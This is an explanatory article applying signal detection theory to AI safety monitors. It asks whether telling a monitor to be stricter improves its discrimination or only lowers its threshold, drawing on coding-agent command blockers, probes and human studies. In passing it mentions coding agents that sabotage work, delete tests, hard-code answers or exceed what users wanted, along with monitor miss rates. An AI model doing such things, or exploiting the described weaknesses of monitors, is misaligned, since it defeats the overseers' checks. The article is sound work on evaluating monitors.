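# Does telling an AI monitor to be more careful change its discrimination or only its threshold?

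## What is the difference between discrimination and threshold?

In AI safety, a monitor is an automated system that decides whether to flag a piece of work or behaviour as bad. It may grade a chatbot's answers, for example, or read the commands that a coding agent wants to run and stop the dangerous ones. Many monitors are language models that people steer with written instructions. If a monitor lets bad cases through, its operators can easily add a line telling it to be extra careful. That line could improve the monitor's discrimination, which is how well it separates bad cases from good ones, or it could just lower the monitor's threshold, which is how much evidence of a fault it needs before it flags. Signal detection theory, which psychologists and engineers developed in the 1950s, has a separate measure for each.

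An engineer at Anthropic ran into this problem in practice while building a system in which one AI agent writes an application and another tests it. In early runs, the testing agent found real faults, decided they were minor, and approved the work anyway. The engineer read its logs, looked for verdicts that a person would have disputed, and rewrote the prompt to correct them. After several rounds, the grading looked reasonable. The engineer described bugs that the tuned agent caught, but did not report how often it rejected sound work.

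That missing rate matters because a monitor that flags everything catches every bad case. *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) illustrates this with a memory test. A participant studies 25 faces, sees the same 25 again, and answers "yes, I saw this one" every time. This perfect score is equally compatible with an excellent memory and total amnesia. Distinguishing the two requires mixing in new faces. Similarly, telling a monitor to be careful has made it a better detector only if it catches more bad cases without flagging more good ones, or if it catches more than the old monitor would have at the same false alarm rate.

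### Two overlapping distributions

Landy introduces the model in *Signal Detection Theory* with an example. On a foggy street at night, you hear something like footsteps, catch a trace of perfume, and half see an outline, and you have to decide whether someone is there. The model assumes that you combine these hints into a single number, the strength of the evidence. This number tends to be higher when someone is there than when the street is empty, but it varies from one occasion to the next even when the situation is the same.

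Suppose a monitor reads a change that a coding agent has made to a program and combines the features that suggest a fault, such as a deleted test or a hard-coded answer, into one number. Bad changes score higher on average, but skilful sabotage may look ordinary and a clumsy honest repair may look suspicious. On a plot of the scores, the good changes form one hump and the bad changes form a second hump further to the right that overlaps the first.

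The monitor has to turn this number into a decision, and it does so with a cut-off. Above the cut-off it flags; below, it lets the case pass. Because the humps overlap, no cut-off avoids every error, and four outcomes are possible:

| | Monitor flags | Monitor passes |
|---|---|---|
| Bad case | Hit | Miss |
| Good case | False alarm | Correct pass |

The hit rate is the share of bad cases the monitor flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of good cases it flags. The other two rates in the table can be calculated from these, because the miss rate is one minus the hit rate and the correct-rejection rate is one minus the false-alarm rate.

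Lowering the score at which a monitor flags a case changes its threshold. The monitor then flags more bad cases (hits) and more good ones (false alarms), but the distributions of scores for good and bad cases stay the same. An improvement in discrimination changes the distributions themselves, moving them further apart or making them narrower, so that fewer good and bad cases get similar scores.

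The theory is useful even if nobody finds such a number inside a language model. Some monitors output one as a score. When a monitor answers only yes or no, researchers can use the theory to infer the position of the humps from the pattern of errors.

### Measuring each one

The usual measures of discrimination and threshold use a function called z, which is defined using the standard normal curve, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The value z(*p*) is the point on the horizontal axis that has a share *p* of the area under the curve to its left. Half the area lies to the left of the mean, so z(0.5) = 0. 84.1% of the area lies to the left of the point one standard deviation above the mean, so z(0.841) = 1, and by symmetry z(0.159) = −1.

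With H for the hit rate and F for the false-alarm rate, the formulas are:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

d′, pronounced "d prime", measures discrimination as the distance between the middles of the two humps, in standard deviations. If 84.1% of bad cases lie above the cut-off, the cut-off is one standard deviation below the middle of the bad hump. If 15.9% of good cases lie above the cut-off, it is one standard deviation above the middle of the good hump. The humps are then two standard deviations apart, so d′ is 2. When d′ is 0, the humps coincide and the monitor does no better than chance.

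The second, c, measures threshold as the distance from the midpoint between the humps to the cut-off, again in standard deviations. When c = 0, the cut-off is at the midpoint, and the monitor misses bad cases at the same rate as it flags good ones.

Both formulas assume normal distributions of equal width. If the widths differ, d′ can change even when only the cut-off has moved. The formulas also break down when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, because z is then infinite. This happens easily in small tests, such as when a monitor catches all 20 of 20 bad cases, even though its true d′ is probably finite. A common remedy, which Landy describes as the less biased of two, is to add half a case to each of the four cells before computing the rates.

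A monitor's operating point is its hit rate and false-alarm rate at the threshold it uses. Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which runs from the corner where the monitor flags nothing to the corner where it flags everything. The curve for a monitor that guesses is a straight diagonal between those corners, and the curve for a better monitor bows towards the corner with all hits and no false alarms. The threshold sets the monitor's operating point on the curve, and the curve itself depends on the monitor's discrimination.

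The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, measures discrimination without reference to any cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen bad case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen good one, and it runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation. Under the equal-width normal model, it equals Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the inverse of z and turns distances back into shares.

### A thousand bad cases and a thousand good ones

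Suppose a monitor with d′ = 2 and c = 0 reads 1,000 bad cases and 1,000 good ones. It flags 841 of the bad cases (hits) and 159 of the good ones (false alarms). It misses the other 159 bad cases, and its operator wants to reduce that number. The table compares two ways to do so, making the same monitor more vigilant or replacing it with one that discriminates better.

| Monitor | d′ | c | Hits | False alarms | AUC |
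|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 0 | 841 | 159 | 0.92 |
| Same monitor, more vigilant | 2 | −0.5 | 933 | 309 | 0.92 |
| Better monitor | 3 | 0 | 933 | 67 | 0.98 |

The vigilant monitor and the better monitor both catch 92 more bad cases, but the vigilant one also raises 150 more false alarms, while the better one raises 92 fewer. Counting only hits would miss this difference. The formulas show it using only the hit and false-alarm rates. For the vigilant monitor, z(0.933) is 1.5 and z(0.309) is −0.5, so d′ is still 2 and only c has changed.

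Each extra hit also brings more false alarms as the threshold falls. At c = −1, the original monitor reaches 977 hits with 500 false alarms, so the last 44 hits added 191 false alarms. The better monitor could reach the same 977 hits with 159 false alarms, the number the original raised at the start. Lowering the threshold may still be the right choice, depending on how much harm each kind of error does and how rare bad cases are, but the operator should know that it reduces one kind of error by increasing the other.

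Overall accuracy does not isolate discrimination either. The original monitor judges 84.1% of the 2,000 cases correctly and the vigilant one 81.2%, although the two separate good from bad equally well. Models with similar accuracy can also have different thresholds. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a test of whether language models call a software tool when they should. Two small models, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, reached balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64. The first rarely called the tool, even where it should have, and the second called it on most examples, including many where it should not have. They distinguished examples that needed the tool from those that didn't about equally well, but their thresholds needed to move in opposite directions.

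Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a monitor that approves or blocks the actions of the company's coding agent in place of the user. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the testers stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands and the monitor stopped 89% of the same commands. We can't tell from these hit rates alone how much of the gap is due to discrimination. Users of the product approve 97% of the requests they see, so part of the gap may well be due to people having a higher threshold for blocking anything. Indiscriminate blocking probably doesn't explain the monitor's 89%, because it blocked only 0.4% of actions in an earlier measurement on ordinary traffic from Anthropic's own employees. But that measurement used an earlier version of the monitor and different work, so a false-alarm count from the experiment itself would have been better evidence.

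### Signs and words that point both ways

From here on, flagging is the positive response, so a hit is a bad case that the monitor flags, and a positive c means a tendency not to flag. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models that oversee other systems' recommendations, uses the same convention. Its hits are errors that the model rejects, and a more negative c means a stronger tendency to reject.

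Many experiments instead ask a judge whether an answer is correct, so "yes" means approval. If approval counts as the positive response, d′ stays the same but c changes sign, and a monitor that is reluctant to flag appears eager to approve. Some authors also measure c from a different starting point. Landy gives the example of an observer with 47 hits in 60 signal trials and 21 false alarms in 60 no-signal trials, and gets c = 0.385 because he measures from the middle of the no-signal hump. Measured from the midpoint between the humps, c is about −0.20 for the same observer, who therefore leans slightly towards "yes" even though the positive value looks like reluctance.

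"Strict" has opposite meanings in psychology and everyday speech. In psychology, a strict criterion demands a lot of evidence. *Invisible stimuli, implicit thresholds* (Schmidt, 2013) uses the word this way when it says that a stricter criterion lowers false alarms at the expense of hits, while a more lenient one raises both. In everyday speech, a strict judge or teacher finds fault more readily. Operators use the everyday sense when they instruct monitors, so here a strict monitor is one that has a low threshold and flags more, and a lenient monitor flags less.

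"Conservative" is also ambiguous. Dong and colleagues call a model conservative when it is slow to act, which in a monitor would mean slow to flag, but Anthropic's engineers call their command-blocking monitor conservative because it is quick to block. "Sensitivity" is even more ambiguous. It means discrimination in signal detection theory and the hit rate in medicine, while in casual use a "more sensitive" alarm is one that goes off more easily because its threshold is lower.

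### Monitors that give verdicts and monitors that give scores

How an operator can move a threshold depends on what the monitor returns. Some monitors return only a verdict, such as pass or fail, while others return a score that a separate rule compares with a cut-off.

The verdict type is common where a language model replaces a human reviewer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a command-blocking system with two stages. The first reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed action and outputs a one-word verdict, under an instruction to "err on the side of blocking". If the verdict is to block, the second stage reads the same material, reasons about it at length and makes the final decision. The first stage blocked 8.5% of 10,000 actions from real employee traffic and missed 6.6% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. These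 rates give a d′ of about 2.9 and a c of about −0.07, which is close to neutral. The two stages together blocked 0.4% of the actions and missed 17% of the cases, which gives a d′ of about 3.6 and a c of about 0.85. The full system thus has a much higher threshold for flagging than its first stage, and it also seems to discriminate better, as one might hope given the second stage's reasoning.

These values are uncertain because there were only 52 bad cases. The bad cases also came from a different source than the good ones, so d′ partly reflects how different the two collections are. Anthropic also tested the first stage, with the same prompt, on 1,000 artificial attempts to smuggle data out, and it missed only 1.8%. At the same false alarm rate, that raises its d′ to about 3.5. Because d′ depends on the cases as well as the monitor, two prompts need to be compared on the same set of cases.

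Scores are more common where a monitor has to screen a lot of traffic within a fixed limit on false alarms. Many of these monitors are classifiers, models trained to return a score for one kind of harm. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which studies defences against attempts to talk a chatbot out of its safety rules, sets each system's threshold so that it refuses 0.1% of a set of ordinary conversations, then compares how many attacks get through. Other monitors are probes, small classifiers that read the internal activations of the model they watch instead of its text. Since the model computes those activations anyway, a probe adds very little computation. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe probes that look for requests to help with cyberattacks. Their work informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini, its main language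 model. Each probe returns a score that is checked against a threshold, whereas the prompted language models in the same comparison return a decision directly.

A prompted language model can give scores too. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) ask their monitors to rate suspicion from 1 to 10 and, for models they run themselves, average five ratings of the same material. They also test guard models, which read a safety policy and answer "safe" or "unsafe". Although this answer is a verdict, the probability the model assigns to the word "unsafe" works as a score.

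When a monitor outputs a score, an operator can move the threshold by changing a number, and a single run over labelled cases traces the ROC curve. Even whole-number ratings from 1 to 10 allow nine cut-offs between flagging everything and flagging nothing. A monitor that outputs only a verdict gives one operating point per prompt. To move that point, the operator has to change the prompt's wording, and the new point may lie elsewhere on the same curve or on a different one.

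## By what routes can an instruction change a judgement?

A person told to "be careful" might change how much evidence they demand before reporting a fault. They might also look for longer, attend to different details, widen the definition of a fault, or try to judge more consistently. The textbook version of signal detection theory allows only the first of these changes, because it restricts strategy to the choice of a criterion, c (Sperling and Dosher, 1986). The table gives the effect that each change should have.

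| Route | Expected effect on d′ | Expected effect on c |
|---|---|---|
| Moving the cut-off | None | Falls if the monitor gets stricter, rises if it gets more lenient |
| Gathering more evidence | Rises | None, unless the extra evidence favours one verdict |
| Weighing different evidence | Rises with better cues, falls with worse ones | May move either way |
| Redefining what counts as bad | Depends on whether the answer key uses the same definition | Usually falls as the definition widens |
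| Making the cut-off steadier or noisier | Rises if steadier, falls if noisier | Shrinks towards zero if noisier |

Psychologists have studied all of these in people, though only some of their experiments used an instruction to produce the change.

### Moving the cut-off

In experiments that Swets, Tanner and Birdsall reported in 1961, observers said whether a brief flash had appeared on an evenly lit background. The experimenters kept the flash the same but varied how often it appeared, or how much they paid for hits and charged for false alarms. When these changes favoured answering "yes", hits and false alarms rose together, roughly along one ROC curve. Green and Swets's 1966 textbook made this a standard way to trace a person's curve.

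The frequency of targets moves the cut-off even when nobody mentions it, and this shift can reduce total errors. If only 2% of cases are bad, the monitor with a d′ of 2 from the earlier example makes the fewest errors overall at a c of about 1.95, where it misses 83% of the bad cases. People shift their cut-off in the same direction. In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search simulated airport X-rays for guns and knives, and the volunteers missed far more of them when the share of bags with a weapon fell from 50% to 2%.

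Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, the criterion moved towards "absent" by 1.80 standard deviations. The difference in discrimination was 0.13, with a confidence interval that included zero. Smaller studies tended to report larger criterion shifts, so 1.80 may be too high, but the contrast between the two measures is hard to dismiss. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's group tried seven remedies for the missed targets. The only one that worked, inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback, also raised false alarms.

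Police investigators have the opposite bias. In *He's guilty!* (2002), Meissner and Kassin compared the judgements of investigators and students who watched suspects deny involvement in a crime. Training and experience made people more likely to answer "deceit" but did not improve their discrimination.

Kassin, Meissner and Norwick (2005), in *I'd Know a False Confession if I Saw One*, tested whether an instruction could remove investigators' lean towards believing confessions. They recorded prison inmates confessing to their own crimes and inventing confessions to other people's, and put five of each on a tape. Twenty-eight investigators who knew only that some confessions were true and some false believed 57.9% of the true ones and 73.6% of the false ones. Another 20, who were first told "Half are true and half are false", believed 50.0% of the true ones and 53.0% of the false ones.

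If believing a confession counts as flagging its speaker as guilty, these rates put c at −0.42 without the instruction and −0.04 with it, so the instructed group had almost no lean towards guilt. d′ rose from −0.43 to −0.08, but with ten confessions and so few investigators, this is weak evidence that discrimination improved. The instructed group still performed at about chance and was still confident, with an average rating of 7 out of 10.

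Training against fake news has a similar record. In the online game Bad News, players spread misinformation to learn the tricks. Early evaluators considered the game a success because players rated false headlines as less reliable after playing. But *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023) reports four replications that included more true posts in the test, and in these, belief in the true posts fell as much, or nearly as much, as belief in the false ones.

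Also in 2023, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed all the available data on the game with ROC curves. *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) summarises the results. In one experiment with 1,216 players, response bias moved 0.37 standard deviations towards disbelief, while discrimination changed by 0.02. Discrimination clearly improved in only two datasets, and both had flaws. One compared invented headlines with true ones so famous that players already rated them near the top of the scale. The other, with 1,002 Indian participants, showed everyone the same set of headlines before the game and the same different set after it, so discrimination may have improved because the second set was easier. When Seabrooke and colleagues repeated that design with 150 Indian participants and swapped the sets for half of them, neither discrimination nor bias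 changed.

In a more recent experiment with 882 players, discrimination rose by 0.19 standard deviations and players became slightly more trusting. Usually, though, the game has made players more sceptical of both true and false items.

A shift in c can happen without anyone deciding to demand less evidence. If every case starts to look half a standard deviation more suspicious and the cut-off stays where it was, the verdicts are the same as if the cut-off had dropped by that amount. An operator who only needs to predict hits and false alarms can ignore the difference, but it matters to anyone who wants to know what happened inside the observer.

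### Gathering more evidence

Discrimination can also change while the cases stay the same. In a vigilance task, a person watches for rare signals for a long time, as a radar operator does. Detections tend to fall over time, partly because the threshold rises. But when See, Howe, Warm and Dember pooled vigilance experiments in 1995, they found that discrimination often declined too, by an amount that depended on the task. If attention can lapse, an instruction that restores it could raise d′. Their analysis covered time on watch rather than the wording of instructions, so it shows only that such an effect is possible.

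One direct way to raise d′ is to look more than once. In early experiments, Swets had people listen for pulsed tones in noise. The experimenter fixed the number of observations in one study, and the listeners chose when to stop in another. If the noise in each observation is independent and the listener combines the observations perfectly, d′ grows with the square root of the number of observations, so four observations double it. In *Deferred decision in human signal detection*, Swets and Birdsall concluded that people can accumulate evidence in this optimal way, although some common training procedures lead them to a less efficient method.

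The drift-diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff introduced in 1978, describes decisions in which evidence arrives continuously. A running total starts midway between two boundaries, one for "flag" and one for "pass". Each new scrap of evidence nudges it up or down. On average it moves towards the correct boundary at a speed *v*, called the drift, but noise of size *s* makes it wander. The observer decides when the total reaches either boundary. If the boundaries are a distance *a* apart, the probability of reaching the wrong one is:

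error rate = 1 / (1 + exp(*va*/*s*²))

In this model, the instruction "be accurate, not fast" moves the boundaries further apart. If *va*/*s*² is 1, the observer gets 27% of cases wrong, which corresponds to a d′ of about 1.23. Doubling *a* cuts the errors to 12% and raises d′ to about 2.36, although the quality of the evidence hasn't changed. The average decision also takes about 3.3 times as long, because mean decision time is (*a*/2*v*) × tanh(*va*/2*s*²).

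Because the total starts midway between the boundaries, the two kinds of error stay equally common and c stays at zero. Starting the total closer to the "flag" boundary would make this observer stricter in the everyday sense. "Cautious" can therefore mean two things. Psychologists who use the model call an observer cautious when the boundaries are far apart, which improves discrimination, but an operator who asks for caution may get more flags without better discrimination.

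In the simple model, wide enough boundaries would remove every error, which overstates the benefit of waiting for more evidence. In Ratcliff's fuller version, the drift varies from case to case. The observer then misreads some bad cases, so the evidence drifts towards "pass" and waiting for more only confirms the mistake.

An instruction about speed can change the quality of the evidence used in a decision as well as the model's boundaries. Rae, Heathcote and colleagues tested this in 2014 and found that people under pressure to be fast stopped sooner, but also seemed to base their decisions on poorer evidence, which in the model means a lower drift.

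Extra time does not always help either. Forcing people to answer more slowly was one of the remedies that failed to stop them missing rare targets. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, found that searchers have one criterion for how much evidence an item needs to count as a target and another for when to give up looking. Both criteria shifted with the frequency of targets, so people searched for longer when targets were common, but their d′ did not change.

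### Weighing different evidence

An instruction can improve discrimination if it directs attention to a more informative cue. In the confession study, investigators who heard the confessions on audiotape discriminated better than those who watched them on video. Across investigators and students, a measure of discrimination on which 0.5 is chance was 0.48 with video and 0.63 with sound alone, while response bias hardly differed. Kassin and colleagues suggest that the picture distracts people with cues such as averted eyes, which do not reveal lies. They also cite earlier research in which people who could see the speaker detected lies better when told to concentrate on the words and the voice.

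Courts have tried to do this on a larger scale. In 2012, New Jersey adopted an instruction that explains to jurors how memory works and which features make an eyewitness identification unreliable. Papailiou, Yokum and Robertson (2015), in *The Novel New Jersey Eyewitness Instruction Induces Skepticism but Not Sensitivity*, showed 335 mock jurors a video of a murder trial that depended on one identification. In the version with a strong identification, the officer running the line-up did not know who the suspect was and showed the witness eight photographs. In the weak version, the officer knew, asked leading questions and showed five. The new instruction calls for at least six, which gave jurors a direct reason to doubt the weak identification.

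| Instruction | Convictions, weak identification | Convictions, strong identification |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23% | 26% |
| New Jersey | 9% | 12% |

If we count a conviction as a flag and a strong identification as a case that should be flagged, d′ was 0.10 with the standard instruction and 0.17 with the new one, while c rose from 0.69 to 1.26. The new instruction gave jurors a list of things to look for, but they mainly became less willing to convict, whether the identification was strong or weak. With about 80 jurors in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest gain in discrimination, but it showed no sign of one large enough to justify the new instruction's reputation.

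An older and shorter caution, the *Telfaire* instruction, may have done worse. In an experiment by Greene that Papailiou and colleagues describe, it cut convictions on a strong identification from 41% to 7%, while convictions on a weak one were 3% with or without it. These rates imply that d′ fell from about 1.65 to 0.41, although estimates based on a rate as low as 3% are unreliable. Expert testimony has mostly had the same effect as cautions. According to a summary in *An Examination of the Causes and Solutions to Eyewitness Error*, it made jurors more sceptical in 10 of 12 early studies, but better at telling good identifications from bad in only 2 of the 8 where this could be checked.

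Teaching can improve discrimination, however. Pawlenko and colleagues gave 293 students a written murder case and showed some of them 24 slides on how to assess an identification. With standard instructions, about 30% convicted whether the identification was weak or strong. With the slides, 16% convicted on the weak one and 55% on the strong one, a d′ of about 1.1 compared with almost zero under standard instructions. In Helm's study of 411 mock jurors (*Evaluating witness testimony*, 2021), a direction in the form of training seemed to help people apply what they had learned to the facts of the case better than a basic direction did. The New Jersey text contained much of the same kind of information as Pawlenko's slides, so content alone probably doesn't explain the difference in results. The slides may have worked because they taught a procedure for using the information, but the New Jersey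 and slide experiments also differed in their cases, participants and presentation of the evidence.

### Redefining what counts as bad

When people sort a series of dots into blue and purple, they start to call some of the purple dots blue as blue dots become rarer. Levari and colleagues named this effect prevalence-induced concept change. The reverse happens in airport X-ray screening, where people become less likely to report a target as targets become rarer. Caruso and colleagues attribute much of the difference to feedback. People who get feedback on the dots learn that blue really is rare and become reluctant to answer "blue". Without feedback, people who rarely answer "blue" may begin to doubt their idea of blue and widen it.

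On a single scale such as colour, widening a category and lowering a cut-off are the same thing. They differ when cases vary in more than one way. Suppose a new instruction to be strict leads the monitor with 841 hits and 159 false alarms to treat untidy code as a fault. Of the 1,000 good cases, 200 are untidy but harmless. The monitor used to flag 32 of these and now flags all 200, while its other verdicts stay the same. Its false alarms rise from 159 to 327, and its d′ falls from 2 to 1.45.

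Now suppose the operator agrees that untidy code is a fault and corrects the answer key. The key now has 1,200 bad cases, of which the monitor flags 1,041, and 800 good ones, of which it flags 127, giving a d′ of 2.11. The verdicts are identical in both calculations, and only the definition behind the answer key has changed. An operator should therefore check whether the monitor and the key use the same definition of a fault before reading a fall in d′ as a loss of ability.

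### Making the cut-off steadier or noisier

All the formulas so far assume that the cut-off stays the same across cases. If it moves, the measured d′ falls even though the evidence is as good as ever. Suppose the same monitor judges half its cases at a c of −1 and the other half at a c of +1. Its d′ is 2 in each half, but over all the cases it catches 739 of 1,000 bad ones and flags 261 of 1,000 good ones, which gives a d′ of only 1.28. Its overall c is 0, so the totals don't show that it used two cut-offs.

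If the cut-off varies from case to case along a normal curve with standard deviation σ, the measured d′ is the true one divided by √(1 + σ²). With σ equal to 1, a true d′ of 2 is measured as 1.41. The measured c shrinks by the same factor, so a noisy cut-off looks more neutral than it is. Benjamin, Diaz and Wee argued in 2009 that this noise substantially affects people's performance in memory tests, and that researchers who ignore it mistake an unsteady cut-off for poor memory.

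An instruction that gives a clear rule could raise the measured d′ from 1.41 towards 2 without helping the observer see anything new, while a vague demand could lower it by leaving the observer to decide case by case how much suspicion is enough.

### What the routes would look like in a language model

The following are predictions from research on people, and a language model may not behave as they suggest.

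Wording about how much doubt justifies a flag, such as "flag the action if you are in any doubt", should mostly move the cut-off, so hits and false alarms would rise together and d′ would stay about the same. General warnings probably do the same, since they made jurors and players of Bad News more suspicious without making them more discerning. An early trial suggests that warnings have a similar effect on language models. In *Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026), Gemini-3.6-Flash acted on fewer false notices after being warned about them, but it also carried out far fewer legitimate requests.

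Asking a model to reason at length before its verdict is the nearest equivalent to widening the boundaries. It should raise d′ when the material contains clues that a quick reading would miss. The gain should be smaller than the drift-diffusion example implies, because rereading the same text does not provide independent observations. If the model has misunderstood what a piece of code does, longer reasoning may just build on the misunderstanding.

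A checklist specifies which evidence the monitor should weigh. It should help if its items separate bad cases from good ones and the monitor would otherwise overlook them. The New Jersey result is a reason for doubt, because a model could take a long list of possible faults as a sign that faults are common and simply flag more cases. This should be less likely if the list includes how to check each item and what would clear a case.

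A written policy that defines a violation should bring the definition the monitor applies closer to the operator's, or move it further away if the policy is badly written. The gain in d′ should be largest where the two definitions initially differed most, and close to zero where they already matched and the monitor's errors came from the difficulty of the task.

The effects of adjectives such as "strict", "careful" and "thorough" are the hardest to predict, because these words could act by any of these routes, or by several at once, as pressure for speed did in the experiments by Rae and colleagues. They also don't specify the standard, so a monitor might take "strict" to require perfection in one case and basic competence in the next. Making the model give the same verdict on repeated runs of the same case would not fix this, because the standard could still differ between cases.

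## How can an experiment tell the two changes apart?

A word like "strict" could act by any of these routes, so an operator has to test which one it took. Comparing the old and new prompts on labelled cases by accuracy, recall, precision or F1, the scores developers usually report, is not enough, because all four change when only the threshold changes.

### Summary scores that follow the threshold

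Recall is another name for the hit rate. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are bad, and F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses). The table gives these scores for the monitor with a d′ of 2 at three thresholds. Half of the test cases are bad, except in the last column, where 5% are.

| Threshold | Accuracy | Recall | Precision | F1 | F1 with 5% bad cases |
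|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict (c = −0.5) | 81% | 93% | 75% | 83% | 24% |
| Neutral (c = 0) | 84% | 84% | 84% | 84% | 35% |
| Lenient (c = +0.5) | 81% | 69% | 91% | 79% | 47% |

The monitor separates good cases from bad ones equally well in every row. But moving from the neutral threshold to the lenient one lowers F1 when half the cases are bad and raises it when bad cases are rare, so two teams could test the same prompt and reach opposite conclusions.

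Balanced accuracy, the average of the hit rate and the correct-pass rate, does not depend on the share of bad cases, but it also falls from 84% to 81% when the threshold moves either way. The ratio of the hit rate to the false-alarm rate changes even more, from 3 at the strict threshold to 10 at the lenient one. Psychologists once used this ratio to argue that eyewitnesses are better at telling guilty suspects from innocent ones when they see them one at a time instead of all together. *Reject common measures like d′ and Corrected Recognition, embrace da* (Levi, Danino and colleagues, 2026) attributes this finding to confusing discrimination with bias.

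Testing on only good cases or only bad cases can't tell the two changes apart either. Suppose a new prompt cuts false alarms from 159 to 67 per 1,000 good cases. A monitor whose d′ has risen to 3 would produce that result, and so would the original monitor at the lenient threshold. The first would catch 933 of 1,000 bad cases and the second 691, but a test on good cases alone would not show this difference. *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, 2026) therefore says that interpreting any change in false alarms requires at least a false-alarm rate and a detection rate on faulty work.

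If the hit rate rises and the false alarm rate falls, a threshold shift can't be the whole explanation, because it moves both rates in the same direction. Levi and colleagues accept this pattern as evidence of better discrimination even in old studies that used flawed measures, though it doesn't show how large the improvement was. When both rates rise or both fall, the experimenter needs a measure that stays constant along the monitor's actual ROC curve.

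### Three decades of belief bias

Research on human reasoning shows what can happen without such a measure. In a standard task, people read two premises and judge whether a conclusion follows from them. In 1983, Evans, Barston and Pollard found that people accepted about 70% of invalid conclusions that were believable, such as "some addictive things are not cigarettes", and about 10% of those that were unbelievable. The gap between the acceptance rates for valid and invalid conclusions was also larger for unbelievable ones. Researchers took this as a sign that people reason better about claims they doubt, and built theories to explain why.

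That gap is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. Using it to measure ability assumes that the ROC curve is a straight line, since it treats a 90% hit rate with 60% false alarms as equal to a 40% hit rate with 10% false alarms. In 2010, Dube, Rotello and Heit asked people for confidence ratings as well as verdicts, which gave them several points on each curve and showed that the curves were bent. When they used a measure that fitted the bend, the apparent difference in reasoning ability disappeared, leaving a greater willingness to accept believable conclusions.

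Critics replied that the curve may be straight when people give only a plain verdict. Later work has mostly supported the reanalysis. Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2019), in *Belief bias is response bias*, reached the same conclusion with a different signal detection model. But according to *The neural correlates of belief bias*, Trippas and colleagues found in 2013 that believability also affected accuracy in some conditions, such as when people had unlimited time or the arguments were complex. The original experiments replicated easily, so repeating them would not have exposed the problem.

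### When d′ is wrong too

d′ allows for a curved ROC, but it assumes that the scores of good and bad cases are equally spread out. Suppose that good cases follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, while bad cases are more varied, with mean 2 and standard deviation 1.67. If the monitor flags everything above a cut-off *k*, then z(F) = −*k* and z(H) = (2 − *k*)/1.67, which is about 1.2 − 0.6*k*. Subtracting one from the other gives:

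d′ = 1.2 + 0.4*k*

| Cut-off *k* | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 50% | 1.2 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 73% | 16% | 1.6 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 50% | 2% | 2.0 | 0.85 |

An experimenter who had only the first and last rows would report that a lenient prompt raised d′ by two thirds, even though only the cut-off had moved.

More data make this error more likely. Levi and colleagues simulated experiments in which two conditions differed only in threshold. They ran each of 1,962 combinations of settings 10,000 times. A sound test should find a false difference in discrimination 5% of the time. When one distribution was 25% wider than the other, the error rate of d′ rose with the number of participants and trials until it reached 100%. The problem also appears in real data. In *Correcting for unequal variance in signal detection models using response time*, Miyoshi, Rahnev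 and Lau (2026) reanalysed 11 datasets in which people had to detect a faint pattern or letter. On average, d′ was 29% higher than a measure that allows for unequal spread and uses confidence ratings, and the overestimate tended to be larger for people who were reluctant to say "yes".

To check for unequal spread, the experimenter needs several points on the ROC curve. Plotting z(H) against z(F) at each cut-off gives a z-ROC, which is a straight line if both distributions are normal. Its slope, *s*, is the standard deviation of the good cases divided by that of the bad ones. d′ assumes a slope of 1. In the example the slope is 0.6. A measure called d_a takes the slope into account:

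d_a = √(2 / (1 + *s*²)) × [z(H) − *s* × z(F)]

It is about 1.45 at every cut-off in the table. In simulations by Levi and colleagues, its error rate stayed near 5% in most cases with normal distributions, but rose when the distributions had a different shape or there were too few trials to estimate the slope well.

If an old experiment reports only one pair of rates per prompt, the likely direction of the bias can still help interpret a change in d′. With a slope below 1, a monitor that is more reluctant to flag gets a higher d′, so a rise in d′ after a strict instruction is hard to attribute to the threshold. The threshold could explain the same rise if the slope is above 1. The two measures disagree for at least one monitor of AI agents.

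### A study in which both changed

Language models can also have unequal spreads. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) asked each of three small models 8,000 factual questions at seven temperature settings, for a total of 168,000 trials. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next word. The evidence for each answer was the average log-probability that the model had assigned to the words it wrote, and Cacioli measured how well this number separated correct answers from incorrect ones.

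Across all 42 combinations of model, question set and temperature, the z-ROC slopes ranged from about 0.52 to 0.87. Slopes below 1 mean that the scores of correct answers were more spread out than those of incorrect answers, because Cacioli counts a correct answer as the signal. For a monitor that flags incorrect answers, the slopes invert to between about 1.15 and 1.92, and a stricter threshold would look like better discrimination. A monitor that reads code or agent transcripts may well have different slopes, so its operator has to measure them.

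Cacioli preregistered a prediction that temperature would move only the threshold and that AUC would change by no more than 0.016. Instead, the threshold moved and AUC also rose, by between 0.071 and 0.146 from the lowest temperature to the highest. For the model without instruction training, on one of the two question sets, AUC rose from 0.75 to 0.86. Its threshold c, calculated with incorrect answers as the cases to flag, fell from 2.51 to 1.43. Its accuracy on the questions fell from 59% to 34%, so the higher AUC did not come from better knowledge.

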